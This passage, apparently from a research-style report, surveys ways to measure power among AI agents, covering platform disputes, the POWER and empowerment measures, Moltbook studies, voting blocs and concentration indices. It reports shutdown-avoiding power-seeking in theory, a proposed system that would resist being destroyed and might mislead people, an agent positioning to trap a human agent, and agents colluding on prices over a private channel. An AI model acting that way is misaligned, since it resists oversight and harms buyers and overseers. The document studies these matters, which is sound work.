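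Amazon soon relied on those terms. The appeals court left its ruling in place in September, according to *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026). Later that month, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, with a notice that unauthorised agents violate its Conditions of Use. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse, and that Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity the day after the blocking began. On December 1, a federal judge cut some of the new claims but let those about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026).

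Amazon's power to exclude agents therefore rests on more than one law, and it also depends on being able to recognise them. Browsers send websites a short text, the user-agent string, that can reveal that an agent is in use. Perplexity chose not to have its assistant identify itself this way, which Judge Smith describes as the core of the dispute, because the string would let Amazon block the assistant. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself either, yet Amazon managed to block it. A rule that agents must identify themselves makes their use more transparent, but it also makes a platform's veto much easier to enforce.

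Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. According to Constantin, it also objects that agents skip the personalised parts of its pages. Perplexity has argued that Amazon really wants people to see its advertising. On either account, an agent that chooses products by its own criteria weakens Amazon's power over what its customers see and buy. Amazon also has its own AI agents, so its decisions about which agents to allow affect its competitors.

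Emerson's principle suggests a way to measure whether Meta or Amazon has more power here. Muse's users can shop on Amazon without Muse, or use Muse at other shops. If most of them go back to Amazon and stop using Muse, Meta depended heavily on Amazon. If most keep Muse and buy elsewhere, Amazon depended more on access to Muse's users than its decision to block the agent would suggest. Seasonal changes could look like an effect of the block in a before-and-after comparison, so the comparison should include Muse users who never shopped on Amazon.

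### Who decides how agents behave

Companies that make models can set rules that apply in every market their agents enter. In October 2026, NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* relayed a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic was consulting law firms about "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests. The questions include how often an agent should check with its user and how it can judge another agent's reliability without becoming increasingly suspicious. Clubic points out that the companies designing these agents write the rules until there is a law.

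In Project Swap, Anthropic's book exchange, agents told to help everyone leave with a book accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often as agents told only to be ruthless, according to Clubic, though average scores differed by just 0.02. This suggests that a conciliatory norm can change how often an agent gives way while hardly changing the average result. If one provider adopted such a norm and its rivals didn't, its customers might bear most of the loss. Researchers could estimate that loss by running the same negotiations with neither side, one side and both sides following the norm.

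Anthropic has also considered having users sign a document, which Realtid likens to a power of attorney, confirming their agent's task and the rules it must follow. This could change bargaining power as well as prevent fraud. If the document proved that B had no authority to pay more than 430, A could no longer dismiss that limit as a bluff. But if every buyer's document had to state its true maximum, A would know the most it could demand. Whoever decides what the document must contain would therefore affect prices in deals they took no part in.

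Clubic reports that France's competition authority called in July for open standards in commerce between agents, so that no dominant company could dictate the rules alone. An open standard would make B's owner less dependent on any one provider or marketplace. But some group would still have to agree on the standard, and the companies whose votes were needed to approve it would have pivotal power over everyone who used it.

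## Capacity: power that an agent holds without using it

Capacity is how well an agent could achieve a wide range of goals, and it may not be visible in the agent's behavior. An agent with administrator rights may never threaten to lock the others out, just as K may never refuse an order.

### Power as an ability

In *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), Peter Morriss argued that power is an ability and rejected two common simplifications. One equates power with its exercise, but K has a veto even on days when it refuses nothing. The other equates power with the resources behind it, such as money or a list of permissions, but an agent may hold a permission that gets it nothing.

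Morriss also asked why people want to know who has power. Someone making plans needs to know what others could do to them. Someone assigning blame needs to know who could have prevented the harm. Someone judging a whole market may care that one company could shut out the rest, even if it never has.

An unused ability leaves no trace, but we can still test a claim that an agent has one, because the claim predicts what the agent would do if the occasion arose. Similarly, we can check that a dry lump of sugar is soluble by putting another lump from the same box in water. This kind of check is easy with software. K's operator can copy K, give the copy a purchase that breaks the rules and see whether the order stops.

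That test shows what K can do, but not why C drops desks that break K's rules. If K lost its veto and nobody told C, C would keep dropping those desks, so K would still shape C's offers without the capacity to veto them. Detecting this requires the earlier kind of test, which changes what C expects K to do.

The meaning of "could" also needs to be specified. If K is instructed to approve every compliant desk, a copy of K will probably never refuse one. Measures of capacity therefore keep an agent's position fixed and vary its goal, to estimate how well an agent in K's place could achieve something else.

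### Averaging over possible goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this idea into a formula, which they call POWER. A goal is a reward function R, which gives every state of the world a number. V*(s) is the most reward that an agent with that goal could collect from state s onwards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. Then

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals of [V*(s) − R(s)]

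The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The factor in front turns a sum of rewards into an average reward per step.

Suppose B can buy from A, buy from C or keep the old desks, and has to live with its choice. Each possible goal gives each outcome a reward between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. With one reachable outcome, B gets 1/2 on average. With n outcomes, B picks the best of n random numbers. The chance that all of them are below x is xⁿ, so the average of the best is

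∫ (1 − xⁿ) dx = n/(n + 1), taken from 0 to 1

That gives 2/3 for two outcomes and 3/4 for three. An agent that closes one of B's three options lowers B's value by 3/4 − 2/3 = 1/12. Closing another lowers it by 1/6, twice as much, because B then has no choice left. If B had started with ten options, losing one would lower its value by 1/110.

Turner and colleagues developed the measure to study whether capable agents would tend to seek power. They proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Many environments in which someone can shut the agent down have these symmetries, and shutdown would leave the agent with no options.

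### Several agents at once

B's options depend on what K does, so POWER needs an assumption about the other agents. Turner's first idea was to count only what an agent could achieve if all the others did their best to stop it, which resembles Weber's "despite resistance". In the office-equipment market, B's POWER would then be 1/2 regardless of what K was actually like, because the measure would assume a hostile K that refused every purchase.

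Stavrianos, in a 2021 post written under Turner's mentorship, instead holds the other agents' strategies fixed:

POWER of agent i = average over i's goals of [the best expected reward i could get, given the others' strategies]

B's POWER is 3/4 if K approves everything and 1/2 if K refuses everything. The difference of 1/4 measures how much POWER K could take from B, and it is the same whether or not K has ever refused an order.

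Stavrianos also proved that when players' rewards always add up to the same total, their POWER adds up to at least that total, and equals it exactly when no player could gain by changing strategy alone. Suppose A and C each score 1 for winning B's order and 0 for losing it, and B buys from the cheaper supplier or tosses a coin if their prices are equal. If both plan to quote 450, either could win for certain by quoting 449, so each has a POWER of 1 and the total is 2, although there is only one order. If both quote the lowest price their principals allow, and that price is the same, neither can do better than the coin toss and the total falls to 1.

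A's POWER can therefore fall because C stops making mistakes, even if nobody takes anything from A. Stavrianos expects that as agents improve, a gain in one agent's power will increasingly reduce another's.

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, looked for such conflicts in a maze of 31 cells. One agent, standing for a human, first learned the best behaviour for each of many random goals in a fixed environment. A second agent, standing for a powerful AI, then learned the best response to each of those behaviours. Harris and Suo calculated both agents' POWER for every pair of positions and correlated the two. A positive correlation means that positions good for one agent tend to be good for the other, and a negative correlation means that they tend to be bad for it.

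| | Agents can share a cell | Agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, although the two agents' goals were statistically unrelated. Much of this is probably because each goal gave a random reward to every pair of positions, so each agent cared where the other one stood. Agents with unrelated goals can conflict when they care about the same outcome, but they needn't if each cares only about its own position.

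Blocking had opposite effects on short-sighted and far-sighted agents. Short-sighted agents both lost options when they stood next to each other, so both had a reason to keep apart. The far-sighted AI agent had its highest POWER where it was two steps from being able to trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor. An evaluator can therefore use POWER to detect a threat before any agent makes it, which isn't possible from a log of moves.

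The experiment favours the AI agent because the human agent never adapts to it. B's operator, by contrast, could rewrite B's instructions after one bad deal. The correlation also weights all positions equally, including any the agents would rarely reach. Researchers who want to change these assumptions can use POWERplay, an open-source tool that Harris helped release for estimating POWER in simulated environments.

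### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure in 2005 that doesn't need a list of goals. Their measure, empowerment, treats the world as a communication channel and asks how much information an agent could send into its own future through its choice of actions:

empowerment = max I(action; later state), taken over all the ways the agent could choose its actions

I is the mutual information, or how much knowing the later state reduces uncertainty about the action. If B can bring about two distinct outcomes, its empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit, and with three it is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Ten actions that all lead to the same outcome give 0 bits.

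*Empowerment* (2013) explains that the measure counts only potential influence. An agent's usual behaviour doesn't affect the measure, because the maximum covers every way the agent could act. K therefore has 1 bit of empowerment over each order that it could either approve or refuse, even if it has approved every order so far.

Other agents count as part of the channel. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) computes a person's empowerment after averaging over what a robot might do. If K refused half of B's orders at random, B's choice between ordering and not ordering would carry 0.32 bits instead of 1, because a missing delivery could mean either that B had not ordered or that K had refused.

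### Which goals count

A POWER score depends on the goals that go into the average. If all of them are about getting new desks, B's score doesn't fall when someone removes the option of keeping the old ones. Turner and colleagues show that some comparisons are still fairly robust to the choice of goals. If one position offers a copy of everything another offers, and more, it scores higher at least as often as it scores lower when we shuffle the rewards among the outcomes in every possible way.

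This helps only if the shuffled goals are plausible, and some of them would fit only a company that prefers to have no furniture at all. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) gives the example of a job applicant, who may be better off in salary talks with one strong offer than with several poor ones. Similarly, one good offer from C may help B more than five bad ones from other suppliers.

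Empowerment has the same problem, because someone has to decide which outcomes count as distinct. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this choice explicit with a "sensor" that selects the parts of the future an agent seeks to control. If the sensor registers the colour of the desks, a choice between grey and black adds one bit to B's empowerment, even if nobody at the company cares what colour the desks are.

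Turner has since raised a different concern, warning at the top of Turner's own copy of the Stavrianos post that it is a misconception to treat reward functions as an agent's goals, because rewards in training shape an agent's behaviour without necessarily becoming what it pursues. This weakens predictions about what trained agents will seek, but it matters less for measuring capacity, where a reward function is only a way of scoring outcomes.

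### Agents that don't play perfectly

POWER and empowerment both assume that an agent makes the best possible use of every option. A perfect player would type the right password on its first attempt, so a login page would not stop it. If B were a perfect player, it would also look past M's ranked list whenever that might help, and M would have almost no power over it. Much of M's power comes from the fact that real agents don't play perfectly.

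Turner and colleagues relax the assumption in an appendix. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, build imperfect choices into the measure itself, which they designed for people:

power = log₂ Σ P(goal)²

P(goal) is the probability that a person achieves a goal when aiming for it, given a model of how that person actually behaves. The sum runs over all possible goals. Someone who can achieve any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits, the same as their empowerment. Squaring the probabilities favours reliable options over gambles. The formula allows exponents other than 2, but Heitzig and Potham consider 2 a natural choice.

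The table applies all three measures to some invented positions for B. Each outcome counts as one goal.

| B's position | POWER | Empowerment (bits) | Heitzig and Potham's power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One certain outcome | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Two outcomes, B chooses | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| Two outcomes, a coin toss decides | 0.50 | 0 | −1 |
| Two outcomes, 10% of orders go to the wrong supplier | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
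| Three outcomes, B chooses | 0.75 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Three outcomes, B picks the one it wants 80% of the time | 0.75 | 1.58 | 0.94 |

Misdirected orders lower all three scores, but B's own mistakes lower only the last. By that score, an agent that makes mistakes when choosing among three options has slightly less power than one that chooses perfectly between two.

Extra options can even reduce power. In Heitzig and Potham's model, people make more mistakes when they have more options, and the best number of options is

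k ≈ e^β − 1

where β measures how reliably someone picks what they want. For β = 3 the best number is about 19, and a longer menu leaves the person with less power. This resembles what happened in Microsoft's simulated marketplace, where longer lists of businesses made customers worse off. POWER and empowerment, by contrast, never fall when someone adds an option.

Using a behaviour model has a drawback too, because errors in the model make the score wrong. If B's operator relies on last year's measurements of B's mistakes, the score will probably understate what B can do after an upgrade.

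### The cost of a complete model

All three measures require knowing what would follow from every action in every state. This is feasible for a maze with 961 pairs of positions, but a market in which agents can write any message has far too many states to list. Empowerment also requires a difficult maximisation, which *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) calls "notoriously expensive to compute".

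One possible remedy is to have a language model write a small formal model of the situation. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on nine simple games that already had reference models. Of the 135 formal models generated, 134 passed checks that they ran and were internally consistent, but only 28 exactly matched the reference. Exact matching is a strict test, because two sound models can divide the same situation into states differently. But the most common error was extra structure, and an invented option would inflate a POWER score.

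### Human power as something to protect

Heitzig and Potham don't want only to measure power. They propose that an AI system should aim to preserve and increase the power of the people it affects, without trying to guess what those people want. Their total for a group, in its simplest form, is

total = −Σ 2^(−power), summed over the people affected

Two people with 1 bit each give a total of −1. If the system takes away one person's last choice, that person contributes −1, so no amount of power for the other can raise the total above −1. With an ordinary sum, a large enough gain for the other person would make up for the loss.

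In a small simulation, a robot trained on this objective fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of a person's way in all five training runs, although it had no information about where the person wanted to go. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive similar formulas from a list of axioms. They conclude that the system would often prevent people from destroying it, because they would then lose its help permanently. It might also mislead people about each other's behaviour if that helped them to coordinate. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach.

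Helping one party can also reduce another's power. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines 106 simulated layouts in which an assistant that maximised its user's empowerment reduced a bystander's. When the assistant maximised the sum of the two instead, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of the layouts and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user's reward fell. Heitzig and Potham's total gives more weight to whoever has less power, so maximising it might protect more of the bystanders. This could be tested on the same layouts.

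In the office-equipment market, the power that should be protected belongs to the companies and their staff. B could get an excellent price by signing a five-year exclusive contract with A. Its bargaining results would look good, but its principal would lose the option of buying from anyone else for five years.

### Testing language-model agents

Song and colleagues estimate something close to empowerment from an agent's logs. They train a neural network to predict later observations with and without the agent's action as an input, and the improvement from including the action measures how much it mattered. In one test, an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could manage an online shop. GPT-4o with a short memory logged in in 137 of 182 runs. The estimate averaged 0.268 bits when the agent typed valid login details and −0.094 bits when it typed invalid ones.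 (True empowerment can't be negative, but the estimate can.) The method therefore detected a gain in access without anyone specifying in advance that it should be measured.

But the estimate covers only what the agent actually does, because it drops the maximum from the definition of empowerment. If K approves every order, its action carries no information about what follows, so K scores zero despite its unused veto. The estimate can also reward useless variety. In a customer-service test where every model nearly always failed, smaller models scored higher because they made up many different invalid commands and got many different error messages. Song and colleagues note that empowerment also leaves out indirect influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions. Most of M's power is of this kind.

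A tester can measure capacity more directly by assigning an agent many different goals and recording how often it succeeds. To test K, the tester copies the whole market into a sandbox and gives K a new goal in each batch of runs, such as stopping the purchase, getting C chosen, bringing the price below 420 or delaying delivery by a week. K might stop the purchase every time, get C chosen in 70% of runs and almost never affect the price. These results would reveal K's veto even if the real K has never used it, and show what else K could do with it.

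Each success rate needs a baseline, because some goals are met even when the agent doesn't pursue them. If B picks C in 40% of runs when K has its normal instructions and in 70% when K has the new goal, the new goal adds 30 percentage points. Repeating the test without K's veto shows how much of K's capacity comes from its position, and putting another model in K's place shows how much comes from the model. The tester can also give B a range of goals and compare B's average success when K is helpful and when K is hostile. The difference between those averages is the practical version of the gap between 3/4 and 1/2.

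The list of goals should include some that harm the other agents. In *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Dennis warn that training agents only to succeed at a shared task can produce a team in which one agent's failure or hostility would ruin everyone's results. A tester who assigned only helpful goals would miss this vulnerability.

Failures are harder to interpret than successes. An agent may fail because it refused the goal or barely tried, so the tester should record attempts separately and treat the success rate as a lower bound on capacity. Better instructions or a few more tools might raise that rate. Results also vary from goal to goal, so with a fixed budget it is usually better to test forty goals ten times each than ten goals forty times. Even forty goals will leave out some that nobody thought of, but Song and colleagues' estimate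 could help testers find more, because a step that suddenly opens up many new states, such as a successful login, suggests further goals to test.

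## Which agents count as one party, and how concentrated power is

A test of one agent's capacity can miss the power that several agents have when they act together. Suppose A and C always quote the same terms. B then has one source of desks instead of two, so its fallback of 30 disappears, and with equal bargaining weights the price rises from 435 to 450. Testing either supplier alone would reveal no new ability. So we have to decide which agents to count as one party before we measure power.

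### What to count

The number of parties can differ greatly depending on whether one counts agents or their owners. Moltbook, a discussion forum that opened in January 2026, reserves posting for AI agents. *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz's account of a flaw that exposed the site's database, reports 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents per owner.

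| Unit | Why count it as one party | What the count is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Running copy | It has its own context and permissions | Setting voting rules and access limits |
| Model | Its copies share habits and blind spots | Estimating how many independent opinions a panel has |
| Provider | It can change or withdraw all its models | Planning for an outage or a change of policy |
| Operator | It writes the instructions and can stop the agent | Finding who can correct a fault |
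| Principal | It gains or loses from the result | Working out who benefits |

Suppose two rival shops rent pricing agents from one vendor, which runs both on the same model. There are two running copies and two principals, but one operator, one model and one provider. The agents should count as two sellers when asking who keeps the profit, but as one when asking who could raise both prices with a single edit. Counting all of a provider's models as one party can also be too coarse, since its large and small models may bargain quite differently.

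Outsiders often can't see who owns an agent. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) looked for four signs of coordination among about 27,000 Moltbook agents: identical posts, activity in the same ten-minute windows, numbered variants of one name, and replies to their own posts. They found at least one sign in 13.7% of them. In the clearest case, 136 accounts posted the same cryptocurrency command 2,411 times. But an agent's replies to itself don't show who runs other accounts, and agents with different owners may post identical text because they use the same template. An operator who varied names, wording and timing would escape detection.

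Researchers also can't always tell whether an agent is acting by itself or a person is prompting it. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, treated irregular gaps between posts as a sign of human prompting. By that test, 54.8% of agents with at least five posts looked human-influenced and 15.3% looked autonomous. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, found irregular gaps in 99 of the 100 most active agents still running at the end of their study, but attributed them to scripts that send messages in bursts. Irregular timing alone is therefore not enough to show that a person is prompting an agent.

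### Blocs in a vote

A bloc can have more power than its share of the votes suggests. Suppose nine agents vote by majority, and four of them run on one model and always agree. This bloc and the other five agents make six parties. A party's Shapley–Shubik index is the probability that it completes the majority when the parties join a proposal in random order. If the bloc joins first, it brings only four of the five votes needed. If it joins last, the others have already passed the proposal. It completes the majority in the other four positions, so its index is 4/6, or 67%, although it holds 44% of the votes. Each agent outside the bloc has an index of 7%, down from 11% when all nine vote independently.

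| Agents in the bloc | Share of votes | Shapley–Shubik index | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11% | 27% |
| 2 | 22% | 25% | 55% |
| 3 | 33% | 43% | 78% |
| 4 | 44% | 67% | 94% |
| 5 | 56% | 100% | 100% |

The Banzhaf figure means that a bloc of four would decide 94% of votes if the other five agents tossed coins.

However, there may be nobody who can use this power. If the four agents work for four companies, each company can instruct only its own agent, and if one agent voted differently, the bloc would shrink to three. The provider could change all four votes by updating the model, and so could an outsider who found an argument that the model always accepts.

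The effect of forming a bloc also depends on the voting rule. If a proposal needed all nine votes, the bloc would be one of six parties with a veto, and its Shapley–Shubik index would be 17%. As separate voters, its members would have a combined index of 44%, even though they could block the same proposals either way. In the office-equipment market, forming a bloc raises A and C's joint Shapley–Shubik index from 1/6 to 1/3, because B can no longer replace one with the other. Their joint Banzhaf index stays at 1/4, but B's and K's each fall from 3/8 to 1/4.

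Real copies of a model won't always agree. For n reviewers whose errors have an average correlation of r, a standard estimate of the number of independent opinions is

independent opinions = n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

Four reviewers whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.6 independent reviewers. The correlation should be calculated from errors rather than votes, because competent reviewers will agree on easy cases even if they are independent.

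### Likeness, tacit coordination and agreement

Two suppliers may charge the same price because their agents have the same habits, because each agent adjusts to the other's prices, or because the agents have made a deal. B's owner needs to know which, since hiding each supplier's prices from the other might stop mutual adjustment but would do nothing about a shared habit.

Anthropic found several cases in which agents made the same choice. When 30 agents running on one model started work on a game at the same time, 18 chose the name "mvp-game-loop" for their separate versions of the code. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Anthropic explains that agents differ only in their model, their context and the software around them, so agents that share all three tend to do the same thing. It expects more variety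 in real use, where contexts differ and the agents won't all be Claude models.

Acting alike doesn't necessarily benefit the agents. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents sharing a limited job queue all flooded it with requests. In one run, the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests.

To test how alike agents are, a researcher can run each one without letting it see what the others do. The first round of a pricing game meets this condition, because no seller has yet seen another's price. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports on markets in which four sellers set prices for 200 rounds without communicating. The sellers ran on the cheapest models from four providers, with reasoning off or at its minimum. The competitive price was 1.33, and the price that would maximise the sellers' joint profit was 2.05. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller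 at 2.50, in all 220 cases for each model. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, all four sellers stayed at 3.00, a price so high that each earned less than half the competitive profit.

Tacit coordination requires sellers to react to each other. The usual test is to make one seller cut its price and see whether the others punish it by cutting theirs, then return to the high price. In Lee's experiment, all-Claude markets captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would make, and all-Gemini markets captured 72%. But after round 30, Claude sellers cut their price in response to only 18% of new undercuts, and Gemini sellers to only 22%. The sellers did react somewhat, since these rates are higher than the 3% and 8% of all rounds in which they changed their prices. Still, the high prices seem to result more from the prices at which the sellers started and stopped than from any threat of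 punishment. Forcing undercuts, instead of waiting for them to occur, would give a better test.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for prices that converged and stayed above the competitive level. Two copies of DeepSeek-R1 priced 22% above that level when both aimed for long-run profit. They priced at about the competitive level when both aimed only for immediate profit, so sharing a model was not enough to raise prices. The increase was 10% when only one seller aimed for long-run profit, 7% when one had less data on past prices than the other, and 3% with five sellers that all aimed for long-run profit.

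Keppo and colleagues argue that high prices hurt buyers whatever process produces them. That is a good reason to measure prices, but convergence and high prices alone don't show whether agents are coordinating or merely share habits.

Using different models doesn't reliably restore competition either. Keppo and colleagues found a 21% increase when a large model faced a smaller one, almost the same as with two identical sellers. In Lee's markets, two Claude and two Gemini sellers captured 92% of the extra monopoly profit, while one seller from each of the four providers captured 2%. Neither result differed significantly from the average of the matching single-model markets after correction for multiple tests. Gemini had the most influence over the price in mixed markets and tended to pull it up, but earned less than its Claude and DeepSeek rivals because they priced slightly below it.

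An agreement between agents leaves evidence in their messages. Anthropic's pricing agents fixed their price floors over a private channel, and one of them had warned in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". An evaluator can read the messages to see whether the agents exchanged promises, and re-run the market without the channel to measure how much those promises changed the price.

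Anthropic also counts the price matching through the public listings board as collusion. Matching alone doesn't show collusion, because the agents all paid the same wholesale price, and competing sellers with the same costs would also charge the same price. The price must also stay above the competitive level, and the sellers must respond to each other. The distinction matters in court because, as Lee notes, antitrust law generally requires an agreement.

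### Measuring concentration

Once we have chosen the parties and given each a share of the votes, sales or power, we can measure how unevenly those shares are spread. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which US antitrust agencies use to assess mergers, adds up the squares of the shares. Its inverse is the effective number of parties, or how many equal parties would produce the same HHI. The Gini coefficient compares every party with every other and is zero when all shares are equal:

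HHI = Σ shareᵢ²

effective number = 1 / HHI

Gini = Σ |shareᵢ − shareⱼ| / (2n)

The last sum runs over all ordered pairs of the n parties.

| Parties and shares | HHI | Effective number | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine separate agents, votes | 0.11 | 9 | 0 |
| Bloc of four and five others, votes | 0.26 | 3.9 | 0.28 |
| Bloc of four and five others, Shapley–Shubik | 0.47 | 2.1 | 0.50 |
| Office-equipment market, Shapley–Shubik | 0.36 | 2.8 | 0.47 |
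| The same market with A and C as one | 0.33 | 3.0 | 0.25 |

The HHI depends heavily on which agents are counted as one party. Li found four closely synchronised accounts that wrote 32% of all comments on Moltbook. If they wrote equal amounts, they add 0.03 to the HHI when counted as four parties and 0.10 when counted as one. An HHI based on votes also ignores the voting rule. If five of the nine agents form a bloc, the effective number is 2.8, although the bloc decides every vote.

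The Gini coefficient does not show how many parties there are, because it is zero whether there are two equal parties or nine. Agents with no votes also distort it. Adding nine of them to nine equal voters raises the Gini from 0 to 0.5, while the HHI stays at 0.11.

The last two rows of the table show a more serious problem, because concentration can fall even when a change hurts the buyer. When A and C act as one, B, K and the joint supplier now each have a veto, so all three measures show power as less concentrated, but B pays more for its desks. Someone who saw only the index would take this change for an improvement.

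### Unequal attention on Moltbook

Several studies have used the Gini coefficient to describe Moltbook. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) covers its first twelve days and reports a Gini of 0.60 for posts written but 0.99 for upvotes received. The top 1% of accounts received 97% of the upvotes, and the Gini for upvotes was still 0.79 among the remaining accounts. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the top 1% received 43.5% of upvotes over 40 days.

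The lower figure is probably more accurate for the whole site. Price and colleagues collected 20,040 posts, while Zhang and colleagues used an archive of 137,485 from a slightly shorter period, so the smaller sample may over-represent popular posts. Attention is also less concentrated by another measure. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all interactions.

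Activity on Moltbook was also uneven. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.84 for posts and comments combined, compared with 0.47 for a sample from Reddit, the human forum that Moltbook imitates. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports almost the same figure for Moltbook, and that ten communities held 85% of the posts.

Posting early seems to have helped agents collect upvotes. Price and colleagues divided the agents into four groups by the date of their first post. The earliest quarter averaged 1,692 upvotes each and the latest quarter 1.9, with medians of 21 and 1. But the early agents also had more time to collect upvotes, and their owners may have been more skilled.

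The vote counts are questionable. One agent published code that exploited a flaw in the voting system by sending 50 votes at once. The top post in Zhang and colleagues' data had 730,718 upvotes, about 27 times the number of agents in the data. Wiz could edit other users' posts, and it questioned the integrity of votes and karma, the site's reputation score. The account with the most karma in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data had written only four posts.

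These problems also affect the claim in PropensityLabs' *Power Seeking Agents Are Winning on MoltBook* that 65 accounts flagged for seeking power received 64% of all upvotes. PropensityLabs picked those accounts from the ones that wrote the 1,000 most upvoted posts, so they would have had a large share of the votes whatever they wrote about.

Even genuine upvotes would be weak evidence of influence. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a language classifier to compare comments with the posts they answered, and found no argumentative connection in 64.6% of cases. A popular post may therefore attract many replies without changing what any agent thinks or does. Only rerunning the interaction with a different post in its place could show whether the original had any effect.

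Moltbook's owner probably had more power over the agents than any popular account did. Agents that join the site fetch a file of instructions from its server every 30 minutes and follow it. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that a redesign of this file in March halved the number of posts per day, though other things may have changed at the same time. Even so, direct control over what thousands of agents do is a clear source of power, and upvote counts don't measure it.

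### The AI Power Disparity Index

An index can record several aspects of power for each pair of parties, rather than reducing power to one number. *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes such an index for academia, civil society, the technology sector and governments. These are groups of people and institutions, but the scheme could also apply to AI agents.

It builds on Dahl's work and describes one party's power over another by its bases (the resources it can use), its means (how it uses them), its scope (which of the other's actions it can affect) and its degree (how much it changes the probability of each action). It also includes what each side gives up. For Moltbook's owner, the base is control of the instruction file and the means is editing it. The scope includes how often agents post, and the degree is how much an edit changes that. The owner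 gives up almost nothing by making an edit, and an agent's operator can escape this power by removing Moltbook from the agent's routine.

Kim and colleagues have designed the index but not yet produced any scores. They want a panel of experts to choose the indicators through repeated rounds of surveys and interviews, and they acknowledge that any indicator will be imperfect. A count of press releases, for example, would be a poor measure of a company's ability to set the political agenda. Their four groups are also broad, and one includes both start-ups and the largest technology companies. The index covers only power that one party exercises over another, so it would leave out a veto that K has never used.

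For AI agents, researchers could measure the degree by re-running decisions instead of relying on expert opinion. The costs need a clearer definition first, because Kim and colleagues describe the second party's cost in one place as the cost of complying and in another as the cost of refusing. M has more power over B if B loses a lot by ignoring M's ranking, but less if B loses a lot by following it.

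## Tracking shifts in power over time

A measurement of A's influence on B can go out of date as soon as either agent switches to a new model. Repeating the measurement may give a different result, but the difference reflects a change in A only if everything else stayed the same. If B's model, C's prices and the neutral message have all changed since the last measurement, any of them could explain a rise.

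The operator should store the model versions, prompts, test orders and neutral message with each result. Some of these will eventually have to change, for example when a provider retires a model. The operator can then measure influence with both the old and new setups on the same day and link the two series, as statisticians do when they replace the goods in a price index. If the old neutral message gives an influence of 27 points and the new one gives 24, the operator should add 3 points to later results before comparing them with earlier ones. This assumes that the gap stays at 3 points, so it works best over short periods.

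Four designs for such a series differ in what they hold fixed.

| Design | What varies | What a change in the result can be attributed to |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference opponents | The version of one agent | That agent, against those opponents |
| Repeated cross-play | Every model, in both roles | A buyer, a seller or a particular pairing |
| Replay with one agent swapped | One agent in saved cases | The swap, up to the point where others would have reacted |
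| Break in live logs | Potentially everything, with one known change on a known date | The known change, if nothing else shifted at the same time |

### Fixed reference opponents

To follow one agent over time, a researcher can test every version of it against opponents that never change, because when two language models bargain with each other, a better result for one may only mean that the other got worse. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, built such opponents for price negotiations. Each simulated opponent has a private price limit, a degree of urgency and a stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive), and fixed probabilistic rules use these to generate its offers. Thirteen agents played the same 1,800 episodes, so differences in their results come from the agents or from chance.

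Zhang and colleagues' main score is the average share of the surplus that an agent wins when a deal is possible, counting failed negotiations as zero. They found that leading models already close nearly all possible deals but still differ in how much they win. Deal rates tracked over time would therefore barely change, however much the agents changed.

Because the researcher knows everything about the opponent, the test can also show why an agent falls short. The agent plays the same episodes in three ways. It first works out the opponent's type for itself, then receives the exact probability of each type given the evidence so far, and finally learns the true type. The gap between its usual result and the best possible one is then:

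(result with probabilities − usual result) + (result with true type − result with probabilities) + (best result − result with true type)

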